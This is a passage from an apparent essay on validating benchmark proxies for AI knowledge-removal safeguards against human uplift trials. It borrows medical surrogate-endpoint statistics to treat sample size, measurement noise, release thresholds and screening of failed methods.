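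The proxy's predictions also need to be compared with a simple baseline that predicts the average removal effect for every version. Suppose the average effect is 9 points and this baseline is off by 4.5 points on average. A proxy that is off by 4 points on average is barely more accurate, even if it correlates fairly well with the results.

### How many versions, and how much noise

Twelve versions would give only a rough estimate of how good a proxy is. If the true $r^2$ were 0.64, a standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

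| Versions tested on people | Typical interval for $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.17 to 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.34 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.45 to 0.78 |

Medical researchers have had the same problem. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, too few for their method, so they treated most of the hospitals involved as separate trials, which gave them 50 units. When they simulated trials that varied little from one another, the statistical procedure produced an answer in 44% of runs with 10 trials, 83% with 20 and 98% with 50.

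These intervals assume that the human results are exact. In practice, chance differences between participants make a proxy look worse than it is. If $V$ is the variance of the true removal effects across versions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that chance adds to each measured effect, then on average

$$r^2_{\text{observed}} \approx r^2_{\text{true}} \times \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}.$$

With 200 people per version and a success rate near 60%, the measured success rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so $\sigma^2 \approx 12$. If the true removal effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, $V = 16$, and even a perfect proxy would appear to explain only 57% of the variation in measured effects. All versions can share one intact-model arm. Chance error in that arm shifts every measured removal effect by the same amount, which biases the predictions without weakening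 the correlation, so the shared arm should be larger than the others.

If making another version takes few resources, testing many versions on a few people each is better than testing a few versions on many people. For the same number of participants, it gives a more precise line because the differences peculiar to each version average out. In a desk trial, each person could also use several versions on different problems.

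Showing that a proxy is wrong takes much less evidence. In the invented example, a single arm of 100 people using the reduced model would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the observed 66% would be about three standard errors above the predicted 52%. If the line is well established, one such trial is enough to show that the proxy doesn't work for that kind of removal.

### False assurance and wasted safeguards

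A proxy can err in either direction, with different consequences. Suppose 50% of people in the example succeed using only the internet, and the developer will release a model only if it raises that share by no more than 5 percentage points. The developer releases the reduced model because the benchmark predicts an increase of 2 points, but the actual increase is 16.

Now suppose a different method leaves the model able to recognise correct options but unable to write instructions a novice could follow. The model's score therefore falls only from 75 to 65. The benchmark predicts a success rate of 66%, but a trial would have found 52%. A developer relying on the benchmark would abandon a method that works, and might then choose a harsher one that removes more legitimate biology, or withhold a model that would have been safe to release.

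If false assurance costs $C_F$ and a wasted safeguard costs $C_W$, releasing the model has the lower expected cost only when the probability $p$ that removal has failed satisfies

$$p < \frac{C_W}{C_W + C_F}.$$

If false assurance is 20 times as bad, $p$ has to be below 1 in 21, or about 5%. The ratio should be higher for public weights, because the developer can't withdraw them after discovering the mistake.

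A cautious developer should therefore rely on the lower end of the predicted removal effect instead of its central value. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, propose a measure that does this. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. Suppose that a validation study finds that each point off the benchmark lowers users' success by 0.4 points, with a 95% prediction interval of 6 points either way. The threshold is then 15 points on the benchmark, because

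$$0.4 \times 15 - 6 = 0.$$

But the developer needs a removal effect of at least 15 points, to bring the 20 points that the intact model adds down to 5. For the lower end of the interval to reach 15, the benchmark score would have to fall by 52.5 points, and it can fall by only 50, from 75 to the 25 expected from guessing. This fairly accurate proxy could therefore show that a method has some effect, but even a score of 25 would not show that the effect is large enough.

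### Screening out failed methods

Researchers may be able to use a proxy to identify methods that fail, even if they can't use it to confirm that a method works. Fleming and DeMets recommend a similar approach in medicine. They consider surrogates useful in early trials for deciding whether a treatment is promising enough for a large trial, but would rarely let a surrogate replace the true outcome in the large trial.

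Screening depends on a condition that Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call causal necessity, which means that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. For removal,

$$R \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \neq 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R = 0.$$

If a method that leaves the proxy unchanged also leaves users unaffected, a developer can reject any such method. A change in the proxy still doesn't prove that users are affected. Certifying a method would require a further condition, given in *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on why good surrogates are difficult to find. Under this condition, a treatment that changes the surrogate should also have some effect on the outcome. For a release decision, that effect would also have to be large enough.

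The condition may not hold. If a benchmark has no question about a crucial fact, removing that fact from the model won't change the score, but it may cause users to fail. Average loss may barely change for the same reason. Removal that also makes a model refuse can reduce its help without changing its multiple-choice score. A validation study can test the condition by looking for model versions that clearly lowered users' success without changing the proxy. One well-established case would show that the proxy is unsafe as the only screen.

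The best screening test is probably a broad set of written tasks that the model attempts with the search tools and attacks available to real users, and with retraining if its weights will be public. If the model with the knowledge removed still does as well as the original under those conditions, there is little reason to run a human trial of it.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate methods, five of which work. A screen that passes 95% of the working methods and 40% of the others will leave about 11, so the developer can skip nearly half of the human trials. But only about 44% of the methods that pass will work, so releasing a model because it passed would be a mistake more often than not.

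Regulators sometimes approve a drug based on a surrogate outcome and require a later trial of the true outcome. Fleming and DeMets describe how US regulators conditionally approved flosequinan because it improved heart patients' ability to exercise. In the required trial, the drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A company that serves a model could likewise release it based on proxies, then withdraw it if a human trial showed too much remaining uplift.
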